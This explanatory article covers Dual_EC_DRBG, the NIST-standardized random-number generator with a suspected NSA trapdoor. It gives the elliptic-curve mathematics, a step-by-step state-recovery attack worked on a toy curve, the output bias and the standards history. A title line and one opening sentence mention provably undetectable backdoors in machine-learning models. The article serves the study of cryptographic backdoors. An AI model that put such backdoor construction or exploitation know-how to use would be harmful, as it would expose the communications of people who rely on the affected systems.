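# Dual_EC_DRBG, the standardized random-number generator with a suspected backdoor, and undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models

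## Random numbers, elliptic curves and the bodies that set cryptographic standards

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) is an algorithm for producing the unpredictable numbers that cryptography needs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, standardized it in June 2006. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose two constants in the algorithm could have kept a secret number that makes its output predictable (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015). In September 2013 newspapers, drawing on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In April 2014 NIST announced that it had removed the generator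 from its draft guidance (NIST, 2014), and the final version of June 2015 omits it. Theorists have since proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that machine-learning models can also carry backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Seed, state and output

Most cryptographic algorithms are public, so a message's privacy depends on the key, a long random number that only the sender and recipient should know. Anyone who can guess the key can read the message. Other random numbers don't need to be secret. A nonce, for example, is a number used only once, so that nobody can pass off a recording of an old session as a new one. A computer often sends it unencrypted while setting up a secure connection.

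Computers follow instructions, so they are a poor source of randomness. They collect a little from physical processes, such as thermal noise or the varying time a hard drive takes to find data, and then stretch it into as many numbers as their programs need. Barker and Kelsey (2015) call the short secret input the seed and the stretching algorithm a deterministic random bit generator, or DRBG, in *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*, the revision of the NIST standard that dropped Dual_EC_DRBG. "Deterministic" means that the same seed always gives the same output, so all the uncertainty an opponent faces has to come from the seed.

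Barker and Kelsey measure that uncertainty by the worst case. If the most likely value of the seed has probability p, the seed has −log₂ p bits of "min-entropy". A record of 256 fair coin tosses has 256 bits. A seed that takes the same value half the time has one bit, however long it is, because an attacker who guesses that value first is right half the time.

The output then has to look random to anyone without the seed. Cryptographers make this exact by imagining an opponent, called a distinguisher: an efficient algorithm D that receives a string of bits and answers 1 or 0, according to whether it takes the string for generator output or for true randomness. Mui, Tang and Walsh (2025), in *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator*, give the usual condition. For every such D, the difference

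|Pr[D(generator output) = 1] − Pr[D(truly random string) = 1]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the seed gets longer. This is a demanding standard. A generator can fail it through a slight statistical bias that helps nobody read a single message, so a failure here is a defect but not necessarily a disaster.

Losing the state is a disaster. The state is a secret number (or a few of them) that the generator keeps in memory and changes as it runs. The seed fixes its first value, s₀. An update function f then carries each state to the next, and an output function g turns each state into the numbers that the program receives:

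sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁), rᵢ = g(sᵢ).

Both functions are public, so anyone who learns one state sᵢ can apply f repeatedly to get sᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₂ and so on, then apply g to each to get every later output. The attacker can therefore compute the same keys as the victim's computer without breaking the encryption or accessing the machine.

The function g must therefore be one-way, meaning easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If g returned the state itself, the numbers might still pass every statistical test, but anyone who saw one could compute all that followed. The update function f should also be one-way, so that someone who steals the current state cannot run the generator backwards to recover earlier keys. Barker and Kelsey call this property backtracking resistance. Once the state is exposed, neither f nor g can protect future outputs. The only remedy is to reseed the generator by mixing in enough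 fresh randomness that the attacker can no longer work out the state.

### What a secure connection gives away

An eavesdropper must first see some of the generator's output, which ordinary web traffic supplies. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, opens each connection with a handshake. The client sends a greeting that contains a random value. The server replies with its own random value and a public number computed from a fresh secret. The client also sends a public number, computed the same way from its own secret. Each side combines its secret with the other's public number to get the same result, from which both derive the encryption keys.

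The random values in the greetings have to be sent unencrypted because the two computers do not yet share a key. They don't need to be secret, because their purpose is to make each handshake different from every earlier one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the protocol. Its *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* prescribes 32 bytes from a secure random-number generator in each greeting. In the older versions that were current when products used Dual_EC_DRBG, a server could also send a random session identifier in plain text.

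A server commonly draws these public values and its secret from the same generator, often within a fraction of a second. This is harmless if the generator is sound, because the public outputs reveal nothing about its state. But if someone can work out the state from the outputs, they can use the public values from each handshake to calculate the generator's next few steps, which lead to the server's secret and so to the keys. This works even if the client used an excellent generator, because the server's secret is enough to recover the key that both sides share.

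Random-number generators have failed by accident. A bug in the Debian version of the OpenSSL library, disclosed in 2008, made its random numbers predictable. In *Randomness Improvements for Security Protocols*, Cremers, Garratt and colleagues cite this bug as a failure that can lead to insecure TLS connections, and Dual_EC_DRBG as an example of intentional weakening.

### Elliptic curves and the discrete logarithm problem

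Dual_EC_DRBG uses one-way functions based on elliptic curves. Here, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime p. Arithmetic modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so x and y are whole numbers between 0 and p − 1. The generator uses only a few operations on these points.

Two points on the curve, A and B, can be added by drawing the line through them, finding the third place where it meets the curve, and reflecting that point by changing the sign of y. Adding a point to itself uses the tangent at that point instead. Modulo p there is no curve to draw on, but the formulas that describe the picture still work. An extra "point at infinity" serves as zero.

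Points can also be multiplied by whole numbers, where kP means k copies of P added together. This is fast even when k is enormous, because repeated doubling reaches large multiples in few steps. To compute 100P, one doubles P six times to reach 64P, then adds 64P + 32P + 4P. This takes eight operations, compared with 99 for adding P one copy at a time. A 256-bit multiplier needs about 500 operations at most.

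The last operation turns a point A back into a number by keeping only its x-coordinate, written x(A). This loses only the sign of y, because putting x(A) into the equation of the curve and taking a square root gives y up to its sign. The original point must therefore be A or −A. About half of the numbers below p are x-coordinates of points on the curve.

For example, on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, multiplying the point P = (5, 1) by 2, 3 and 4 gives 2P = (6, 3), 3P = (10, 6) and 4P = (3, 1). The x-coordinates of P, 2P, 3P and so on are 5, 6, 10, 3, 9, 16, 0, 13, 7, and then the same values repeat in reverse order. Apart from that symmetry, they have no evident order. Someone who wants to know which multiple of P equals (0, 6) has to go through the list of multiples, where it is seventh.

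That search is the discrete logarithm problem: given two points P and Q, find the number k for which Q = kP. With 19 points, as here, it is trivial. The curve that matters in the Dual_EC_DRBG case is P-256, one of a family of curves in US government standards. *Description of Dual EC*, a web page that accompanies the paper by Bernstein and colleagues, gives its equation as y² = x³ − 3x + b, where b is a fixed constant of 77 digits and the prime is

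p = 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1.

The curve has close to 2²⁵⁶ points, and the published general methods for finding k from kP on an ordinary computer take around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far too many to carry out. Computing kP from k takes a fraction of a second. This gap makes multiplication on the curve a one-way function.

The number of points on P-256 is also prime, and as Mui and colleagues note, this guarantees that for any two given points other than the point at infinity, a number k linking them exists. The hardness of the problem lies in finding k, which an outsider cannot do. Somebody who picks k first, computes Q = kP and publishes only the two points knows k without having solved the problem, and the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG depends on this.

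### Who writes the standards

Few programmers can judge such constructions, so most take their generators from a published standard. NIST writes standards and guidelines for the federal government's unclassified computer systems, but many companies and foreign organizations also use them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit body, under which a committee called X9 sets standards for banking and finance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of national standards institutes, with ANSI representing the United States.

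Dual_EC_DRBG entered the ANSI, ISO and NIST standards through the same series of drafts. Work on the ANSI document, X9.82, began around 1998, according to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a talk by Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who co-wrote NIST's version. Progress was slow, and in time NIST and the NSA did most of the work, with some help from their Canadian counterparts. NIST then began to develop its own Special Publication (SP) 800-90 alongside X9.82, with essentially the same text. Meanwhile, the US delegation had offered ISO an early version of X9.82, and the resulting standard, ISO 18031, included Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, some months before NIST's did. Later editions of the NIST document are numbered SP 800-90A.

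One of several reasons Kelsey gives for the move to NIST is that X9 did not make its documents public, so academic cryptographers had little chance to comment on drafts. ANSI and ISO also sell their finished standards, while NIST's are free to download. Outside researchers therefore mostly read and attacked the NIST version.

Another of his reasons was that the X9 process did not suit FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standard) validation, the government's certification of cryptographic products. NIST set up the programme in 1995. A company submits its product to an accredited independent laboratory, which tests whether the product implements the approved algorithms as the standards specify. Many federal purchases require the certificate, so a company that wants to sell to the government has good reason to implement the algorithms NIST has approved, exactly as NIST published them. The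 tests can catch a programmer's mistake in implementing an algorithm, but a product that correctly implements a badly designed algorithm should pass.

Random-number generators had no technical need for such uniformity. Two computers must use the same encryption algorithm to communicate, but Barker and Kelsey observe that each can use any generator without affecting the other. Companies could have ignored Dual_EC_DRBG and still communicated with everyone who used it.

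### The NSA's two missions and the four generators

At the time, federal law required NIST to coordinate with the NSA on cryptographic standards, according to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that followed the Snowden disclosures. NIST had good reason to want the agency's advice, since the NSA employed many cryptographers and was responsible for protecting the government's secrets.

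In 2008 the NSA's website described two national missions. Information assurance meant protecting the systems on which US national security depends, and foreign signals intelligence meant collecting and reading the communications of others. These missions can conflict over a public standard, because American agencies and foreign targets may buy the same products. A strong generator helps the NSA protect American systems but makes foreign communications harder to read. A generator that only the NSA could predict would clearly appeal to the agency's signals intelligence staff, and its information assurance staff might tolerate it as long as they trusted the agency to keep the secret.

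SP 800-90 offered three alternatives to Dual_EC_DRBG, all of which remain in the standard. Hash_DRBG uses a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. HMAC_DRBG uses a hash function together with a secret key. CTR_DRBG encrypts successive values of a counter with a block cipher, an algorithm that encrypts data in blocks of fixed size, and outputs the results. All three are much faster than Dual_EC_DRBG, by a factor of thousands according to Bernstein and colleagues.

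According to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the NSA contributed Hash_DRBG and Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST contributed the other two generators. NIST's participants concentrated on the designs that use hash functions and block ciphers because they had expertise in those areas but not in elliptic curves.

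## How one hidden number unlocks the generator

Dual_EC_DRBG works by multiplying two fixed points, P and Q, which the standard supplies on the curve P-256. The state is a whole number s of at most 256 bits, which the generator first obtains by hashing the seed. To update the state, it multiplies P by s and keeps the x-coordinate of the result. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and again keeps the x-coordinate. From a state s₁ it therefore computes

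r₁ = x(s₁Q), the output, and

s₂ = x(s₁P), the next state,

and then does the same again from s₂.

The "Dual" in the name refers to the two points, P and Q. If they were the same point, the output x(s₁P) would also be the next state.

The output reveals the point s₁Q, but the next state comes from s₁P. If P and Q are unrelated, computing s₁P from s₁Q seems to require s₁, and finding s₁ from s₁Q is the discrete logarithm problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) that revealing the point would do little harm in a proper design, because the attacker would still have to solve a new discrete logarithm problem for every output.

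### The attack

Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can avoid this difficulty. Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson announced the attack in 2007 and set it out in a few lines in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. If we ignore for now that the generator trims its output slightly, the attacker sees r₁ and proceeds as follows.

1. Put r₁ into the equation of the curve as x, and take a square root modulo p to get y. This gives the point R = s₁Q.
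2. Multiply R by d. Since dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, the result is the point from which the generator takes its next state.
3. Keep the x-coordinate. This is s₂.

The second step works because d(s₁Q) and s₁(dQ) both equal the sum of d × s₁ copies of Q. The attacker never learns s₁ but doesn't need it, because they can use s₂ to run the public algorithm forwards and compute every later output.

The square root in the first step has two values, so the attacker may pick −R instead of R. The attack still works, because multiplying −R by d gives −s₁P, which has the same x-coordinate as s₁P.

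The attack predicts only later outputs, because recovering s₁ from s₁P would again require solving a discrete logarithm. An eavesdropper who has recorded a long session can get around this by starting from the earliest recorded output. A single exposed output can reveal a lot, since Barker and Kelsey allow the generator to produce up to 2³² blocks, about 129 gigabytes, before it must take in fresh randomness.

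### An example with 19 points

The small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is enough to follow the whole attack by hand. This time let Q be the point (5, 1). Its first six multiples are

Q = (5, 1), 2Q = (6, 3), 3Q = (10, 6), 4Q = (3, 1), 5Q = (9, 16), 6Q = (16, 13).

Because the curve has 19 points, 19Q is zero, 18Q = −Q, 17Q = −2Q and so on. Suppose the designer's secret is d = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). The designer publishes P and Q but not d.

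A user's generator starts from the state s₁ = 2. It outputs x(2Q) = x(6, 3) = 6. Its next state is x(2P) = 16, since 2P = 6Q = (16, 13). Its next output is x(16Q) = 10, since 16Q = −3Q = (10, 11).

The attacker sees only the 6. Substituting x = 6 into the equation gives 6³ + 2·6 + 2 = 230, which is 9 modulo 17, so y is 3 or 14. Taking R = (6, 3), the attacker computes 3R = (16, 13), whose x-coordinate, 16, is the state. They then compute x(16Q) = 10, as the user's machine does. The other root gives R = (6, 14) and 3R = (16, 4), so the state is still 16.

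The table follows the same run for two more steps.

| Step | State (secret) | Output | How the attacker gets the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Never learns it |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | x(3R), from the first output |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | x(16P) |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | x(7P) |

From the third step on, the attacker no longer needs d or any more of the user's output, because they are running a copy of the same generator.

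### The attack at full size

On P-256 an x-coordinate takes 256 bits. The generator drops the top 16 and releases the remaining 240 (30 bytes), so the attacker has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities to try for the missing bits. For each one, they put the guessed bits in front of the known ones, compute x³ − 3x + b, and check whether the result has a square root modulo p. About half the guesses pass, and each of these gives a point on the curve. Multiplying those points by d gives about 32,768 candidates for the next state.

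To find the right candidate, the attacker predicts the next output from each one and compares it with what the victim reveals. Shumow and Ferguson tried this on P-256. They didn't know d for the standard's own points, so they replaced Q with a multiple of P they had computed themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state, with 30 used to generate the candidates and two to choose among them. But with 32,768 candidates and 65,536 possible values for two bytes, one wrong candidate should match by chance in every two attempts on average, so an attacker would sometimes need a third byte.

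The attack takes an average of about 2¹⁵ multiplications on the curve, according to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a page on the website that accompanies the paper by Bernstein and colleagues. A desktop computer can do this quickly. Real products often reveal fewer than 30 consecutive bytes, which makes the search longer.

Using a larger curve does little to stop someone who knows d. The standard also defines versions of the generator on the curves P-384 and P-521, which release 368 and 504 bits at a time. That leaves 16 and 17 bits to guess, so someone who knows d and sees a full block faces at most twice as many guesses as on P-256. The larger curves do make it harder for an outsider to find d.

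### Why d must exist, and who might know it

Because P-256 has a prime number of points, some d with P = dQ must exist. The multiples Q, 2Q, 3Q and so on eventually reach the point at infinity, which is the curve's zero, and then repeat. By Lagrange's theorem, the number of different points in this list divides the total number of points on the curve. Since that total is prime, the list contains either every point or, if Q is the point at infinity, only one. For any other Q, the list therefore includes P, and d is P's place in it.

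Bernstein and colleagues write that the generator is "mathematically guaranteed to have a skeleton key". The number d would exist even if an honest committee had chosen P and Q at random, so its existence is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. The important question is whether anyone knows d, and there are two ways to obtain it.

One way to know d is to choose it. In Dual_EC_DRBG, P is the base point that earlier government standards had already fixed for P-256, so only Q was left to choose. A designer can pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and compute d as the inverse of e, so that d × e leaves remainder 1 when divided by the number of points. Then dQ = deP = P, as required. A computer can find the inverse in a fraction of a second. In the small example, where d is 3 and there are 19 points, e is 13 because 3 × 13 = 39 = 2 × 19 + 1. This gives 13P = (5, 1) = Q.

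This is how anyone makes a key pair in elliptic-curve cryptography, with e as the private key and eP as the public key. Q, which the standard prints as a constant, could therefore be somebody's public key. Barker and Kelsey list its coordinates without explaining where they came from, and Shumow and Ferguson opened their talk with that objection.

The other way is to solve the discrete logarithm problem for P and Q. An outsider who solved it once could unlock every product, past or future, that uses the standard's default points. This is infeasible on P-256 with the best published general methods, although Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from an NSA notice of December 2026 that 256-bit curves may be much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

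No one can tell from the constants alone whether their designer knows d. Imagine three designers who all publish P = (10, 6) and Q = (5, 1) on the small curve. The first picks e = 13, computes Q and keeps e. The second does the same but then destroys the record of e. The third gets Q by hashing a line of poetry and never learns that Q = 13P. Their generators are identical and produce the same output from the same seed, so no statistical test or certification laboratory can tell them apart.

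A designer who kept d could prove it by publishing the number, since anyone can check P = dQ with one multiplication. There is no comparable way for a designer who destroyed d to prove that they no longer know it. They can only offer evidence of how they chose Q, which is hard to produce afterwards if nobody planned for it.

### Kleptography

Adam Young and Moti Yung had worked out the general idea about a decade earlier. In papers published in 1996 and 1997, they asked what a manufacturer could do with a sealed cryptographic device that buyers cannot inspect, and they named the subject kleptography. A crude backdoor might store a secret key in the device, but anyone who took the device apart could find the key and use it too. Young and Yung's device contains the manufacturer's public key instead. Someone who opens it can discover the backdoor but can't use it, because only the manufacturer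 has the private key.

One of their 1997 attacks has nearly the same algebra as Dual_EC_DRBG. It targets Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the trading of public numbers in a TLS handshake. In a simplified version for elliptic curves, the device chooses its first secret, c₁, at random and sends c₁G, where G is a public point. For the next exchange, instead of choosing a new secret at random, it uses a hash of the point c₁Y, where Y = vG is the manufacturer's public key. The manufacturer sees c₁G on the network, multiplies it by the private key v to get c₁Y, and hashes that to obtain the second secret. Replacing G with Q, Y with P and v with d gives the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG, in which only the holder of the private key can turn the public value s₁Q into the next secret.

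Anyone who could read the code of Young and Yung's device would see that it breaks the rules of the protocol, since it computes a number that it should have chosen at random. A product with Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, follows its published specification exactly, and the specification gives a purpose for both points. A careful reader of the specification can see that a trapdoor is possible, as Shumow and Ferguson did, but the secret is outside the product, in whatever record the designer may have kept.

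### Additional input and the change of March 2007

NIST's June 2006 version of the generator blocked the attack in some circumstances. SP 800-90 lets a program supply "additional input" with each request for random bits, such as the system time, a counter value or extra randomness. The generator hashes this input to a 256-bit number h and combines it with the state by XOR (written ⊕), which compares two numbers bit by bit and records a 1 wherever they differ. It does this once per request, before producing the first block.

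Suppose a program asks for one block at a time and supplies additional input each time. The attacker sees a block that came from the state s₁ and uses d to compute the point s₁P, as before. In the 2006 version, however, the generator first computes t = s₁ ⊕ h, so its next state is x(tP) instead of x(s₁P). The attacker knows the point s₁P but not the number s₁, so they can't compute t or the next state, even if they know the additional input exactly.

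Ordinary addition would not have stopped them. They could have multiplied P by the known number h and added the result to s₁P, because (s₁ + h)P = s₁P + hP. XOR differs from addition in that it ignores carries: 3 + 1 is 4, but 3 ⊕ 1 is 2. In general

s₁ ⊕ h = s₁ + h − 2c,

where c is the number that has a 1 in each position where both s₁ and h have one. To correct for c, the attacker would have to guess the bits of s₁ in every position where h has a 1. A typical h has about 128 ones, which leaves about 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* points out that the guess becomes much easier if h has an unusual number of ones, but this rarely happens unless the attacker can control the input.

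The protection did nothing for programs that supplied no additional input. It also failed when a program asked for more than 30 bytes at once and the attacker saw them, because the generator applies the additional input only before the first block of a request. From the first block, the attacker could compute the state behind the second, and then XOR later inputs into it if they could guess them.

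In March 2007 NIST added a step that updates the state once more after each request, replacing s with x(sP). The state stored for the next request is therefore x(s₁P), which an attacker who knows d can compute. The attacker then XORs the additional input into it and continues predicting the output. This still requires knowing or guessing that input, so a program that supplied enough fresh randomness with every request remained safe under both versions. Using a clock reading or a counter as the input gave much less protection than before.

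The table shows what each version of the generator does when asked for one block, and the alternative order that Bernstein and colleagues propose.

| | June 2006 | March 2007 | Alternative order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | t = s ⊕ h | t = s ⊕ h | output x(sQ) |
| Second | s = x(tP) | s = x(tP) | t = s ⊕ h |
| Third | output x(sQ) | output x(sQ) | s = x(tP) |
| Fourth | | s = x(sP) | |

NIST's stated reason for adding the step was backtracking resistance, which protects earlier output if someone steals the current state. Barker (2007) announced the revision in an email of 12 March, *Revisions to NIST Special Publications*, writing that the step had been "inadvertently omitted" and that the generator needed it to provide this protection.

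The 2006 version had a small defect of this kind. After a request, the generator still held the state s₁ from which it had computed the latest block, so an attacker who read the memory at that moment could recompute x(s₁Q). Earlier blocks were safe, because recovering them would require running the update backwards. A program could protect the latest block by requesting one more and discarding it. According to Project Bullrun, the defect probably didn't matter in practice, since an attacker who can read the generator's state can usually read the long-term keys as well.

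The alternative order repairs the same defect with less computation. The generator produces its output, XORs in the additional input, and then updates the state, so the old state is gone by the end of the request. This takes two multiplications for a one-block request, while the 2007 version takes three. It would also have blocked the attack wherever the 2006 version did, because the XOR would still come between the output and the next update.

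NIST did not redraw the diagram of the generator to show the new step, and few people noticed the step's link to the trapdoor. Tanja Lange, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, spotted the change in January 2014. Green and his colleague Stephen Checkoway had already seen that the attack relied on this step, but had not realized it had been added later.

Project Bullrun leaves open whether anyone added the step to restore the attack. Its contributors suspect that the NSA's original design had no additional input, that NIST added it to match the other generators without knowing about the trapdoor, and that the NSA then persuaded NIST to add the step. That would explain why NIST chose a slower repair that happened to help an attacker. But Barker's account also explains the change, and a standards writer who wanted to restore a missing state update could easily have put it at the end without looking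 for a faster arrangement.

### Two ways to disarm the trapdoor

One remedy is verifiable generation, which chooses Q so that nobody is likely to know d. The designer hashes an arbitrary string, called a seed, and uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, the designer tries another seed. The designer publishes the seed and the fixed procedure, so anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it produces Q.

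The number d still exists, but the designer no longer has an easy way to know it. They can't choose a secret e and make the hash output eP, because they can't control the output of a good hash function. P must also be generated by hashing, or have been public beforehand. Otherwise the designer could generate Q by hashing, choose d, and publish P = dQ.

SP 800-90 contained such a recipe in an appendix. Implementers who wanted their own points had to derive P and Q from two different strings with the hash function SHA-512. Their products had to repeat the derivation whenever they set up a new generator, and halt if the points didn't match. Barker and Kelsey gave no strings for the default points, so nobody could check those the same way.

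A published string can raise suspicion if nobody explains where it came from. This happened with the NIST curves, whose constant b comes from hashing a string that the NSA supplied without explanation. Critics could imagine that someone had tried many strings until the hash gave a curve with a weakness only that person knew about. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that the strings were derived from timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure. In 1997 or 1998, a programmer had fed the time of day into a standard Unix random-number function and used the output bytes. The procedure also involved two undocumented selection rules. Valsorda could explain one but not the other, which excluded about half of the otherwise valid strings.

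These findings concern only the curves and don't affect the question of whether the default Q has a trapdoor. Trying many strings would also help a dishonest designer much less with a point than with a curve. To know d, the designer would need a string whose hash matches a multiple of P they had already computed. On a curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points, a match becomes likely only after around 2¹²⁸ hashes and as many multiples, which is as much work as solving the discrete logarithm directly. Publishing a string that hashes to Q, even without explaining how it was chosen, would therefore have been far more convincing evidence that the designer didn't know d than publishing the coordinates alone.

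Shumow and Ferguson suggested going further and generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator. No single number would then unlock every product, and a designer who had prepared one Q in advance would gain nothing.

Their other remedy was to release fewer bits. They considered it reasonable to drop half of each x-coordinate, which on P-256 means dropping 128 bits instead of 16. Someone who knew d would then have to guess the missing half before they could use it, and 2¹²⁸ guesses are too many to try. The generator would be slower, because it would need nearly twice as many steps for the same amount of output. Barker and Kelsey's text already allowed implementers to release any multiple of eight bits up to 240, but they recommended the full 240 for performance.

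## Biased output and the missing security proof

Dual_EC_DRBG drops 16 bits from each x-coordinate, which is too few to make its output look random. An efficient distinguisher can tell the output from truly random bits, so the generator fails the basic test of security. This flaw is separate from the trapdoor. It exists for any P and Q, even if the designers were honest, and an outsider can measure it without knowing d.

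### Where the bias comes from

If the generator released all 256 bits, a distinguisher could check whether each block is the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. Generator output would always pass, but a random block would pass only about half the time, because only about half of the numbers below p are such x-coordinates. The chance of 20 random blocks in a row all passing would be roughly one in a million.

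Dropping bits reduces this difference but does not remove it. There are 65,536 ways to complete a 240-bit block, and about 32,768 of them give x-coordinates. The exact count varies from block to block, typically by about 128, like the number of heads in 65,536 coin tosses. Blocks with more valid completions come up more often, so a typical block is about 0.4% too common or too rare.

A random block matches 65,536 points on average, one for each possible completion. If the generator produced the block, one completion must be valid, and it contributes two points because each valid x-coordinate belongs to two points. The other 65,535 completions contribute one point each on average, which brings the expected total to 65,537. Mui and colleagues prove that the averages differ by one, assuming that the curve's points fall into blocks as if at random.

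### Two attacks in the spring of 2006

NIST published its draft in December 2005. The following March, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent NIST a paper calling the generator flawed. His algorithm predicts the next bit of output correctly about 50.11% of the time, an advantage of 0.0011 over a coin toss. A simple strategy achieves the same advantage. Given all but one bit of a block, it counts the valid completions with a 0 in the missing place and those with a 1, then guesses whichever bit has more.

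In May, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) turned the same idea into a distinguisher in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*. For each block, it counts the points whose x-coordinates end in the block's 240 bits, and outputs "generator" if there are more than 65,536. They ran the count on 1.32 million blocks (330 files of 4,000 blocks each). The normal curve that best fitted their counts had a mean of 65,537.0 and a standard deviation of 255.6. With that many blocks, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.2, so the excess of one point over 65,536 is a real effect.

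The distinguisher is right 50.078% of the time when given a single block and 54.9% of the time when given the average of 4,000 blocks. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko calculated these rates from the fitted curve instead of counting correct guesses. Each file took about two and a half hours on an ordinary PC.

The 54.9% success rate rises with more data. Mui and colleagues estimate that about a million blocks are enough for 95% confidence. That is 30 megabytes of output and about 26 days of work for one PC at the 2006 speed, though the work could be split among many machines.

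The bias did little direct harm, and Gjøsteen himself called its practical impact modest. Brown and Gjøsteen (2007) later argued in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* that the bias is harmless when programs use the output for keys and nonces, because an attacker still can't predict them. If valid x-coordinates are scattered at random, even the most common block is only about 7% more likely than average, which weakens a 240-bit key by roughly a tenth of a bit. The bias matters more in a stream cipher, which combines the output directly with the message, so any pattern in the output carries over into the encrypted text.

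### The claim of "increased assurance"

Dual_EC_DRBG was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so it needed some other advantage. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust offered one at a NIST workshop in July 2004. According to Bernstein and colleagues, he promised "increased assurance" in his slides, in bold and underlined. In the same slides, he discussed biases in the output and how to deal with them, but Gjøsteen later found that the bias was stronger than Johnson had allowed for.

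The idea behind the claim was respectable. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that any successful attack on a generator could be converted into an algorithm for solving a famous mathematical problem. Such a proof is called a reduction. If many mathematicians have failed to solve the problem, users have good reason to trust the generator. Hash functions and block ciphers usually have no such proof, so some users might accept a slow generator that has one.

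NIST published no reduction with the standard. The draft only argued informally that someone who sees the output r₁ cannot find the state s₁ without solving the discrete logarithm problem. Even if this is true, it doesn't protect the generator, because an attacker only needs to compute s₁P from s₁Q, which might be easier than finding s₁ even for someone who doesn't know d.

Kelsey was unsure of the argument too. In an internal draft of the ANSI standard, he wrote that a very conservative designer might choose Dual_EC_DRBG so that a whole system's security would depend on one problem. Bernstein and colleagues report that beneath this he added "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

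Generators with security proofs already existed. Burton Kaliski had presented one based on elliptic curves in 1986, but it output only one bit per step. Dual_EC_DRBG output 240 bits per step, which made it much faster than Kaliski's generator but meant that his proof did not apply to it.

The standard's other generators had also received uneven scrutiny. In *An Analysis of NIST SP 800-90A*, Woodage and Shumow describe the earlier analysis of them as "surprisingly patchy". But those generators were fast, and people had other reasons to use them. Green argues in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* that a proof was the only reason to tolerate Dual_EC_DRBG's slowness. Gjøsteen had similarly doubted that anyone would accept flaws like its bias in a generator built from hash functions or block ciphers, and he thought them even less acceptable in one that relied on number theory.

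### What Brown and Gjøsteen proved

Outsiders tried to supply the missing proof. In March 2006, Daniel Brown of the Canadian cryptography company Certicom posted a first attempt, *Conjectured Security of the ANSI-NIST Elliptic Curve RNG*, which showed that the generator is secure if three conjectures hold. His 2007 paper with Gjøsteen incorporated this work and examined the conjectures more closely. The table lists the conjectures, together with the requirement that Q be random.

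| Assumption | What it means | Status for the standard generator |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Given P, qP and rP, nobody can efficiently tell the point qrP from a random point | Widely believed for P-256 |
| x-logarithm | Nobody can efficiently tell a random multiple of P from xP, where x is the x-coordinate of a random point | Plausible, but new and little studied |
| Truncated point | Nobody can efficiently tell the shortened x-coordinate of a random point from random bits | False when the generator drops 16 bits |
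| Random Q | The attacker has no number linking P and Q | Unknown |

The proof starts from the fact that Q equals qP for some number q, so the output point s₁Q equals q times s₁P. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, someone who doesn't know q can't tell Q, s₁P and s₁Q from three unrelated random points. The output point therefore looks random even to someone who also sees s₁P. This also gives backtracking resistance, meaning that stealing the latest state doesn't help an attacker recognize earlier output.

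The next state, s₂, is the x-coordinate of s₁P. It isn't uniformly random, because it has to be an x-coordinate. Under the x-logarithm assumption, multiplying P by s₂ still gives a point that looks like a random multiple of P. The same argument applies to each later step. Finally, under the truncated-point assumption, truncating the x-coordinates of these random-looking points gives random-looking bits.

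Brown and Gjøsteen give some support for the x-logarithm assumption by proving that if the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, so is a variant of the x-logarithm problem in which the attacker must succeed for any base point, not just P. But the reduction is loose. An attack on the variant with an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ yields an attack on Diffie–Hellman with an advantage of only about 2⁻⁸⁰, which might be too small to contradict the belief that Diffie–Hellman is hard.

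The proof fails for the standard's recommended settings because the truncated-point assumption is false there. Brown and Gjøsteen calculate that the best distinguisher has an advantage of about 1/641 on one block when the generator drops 16 bits. This agrees with the Eindhoven result, in which the distinguisher classifies 50.156% of generator blocks and 50% of random blocks as generator output. The theorem therefore supports the first half of the design, which produces the points, but not the 240-bit blocks that users received.

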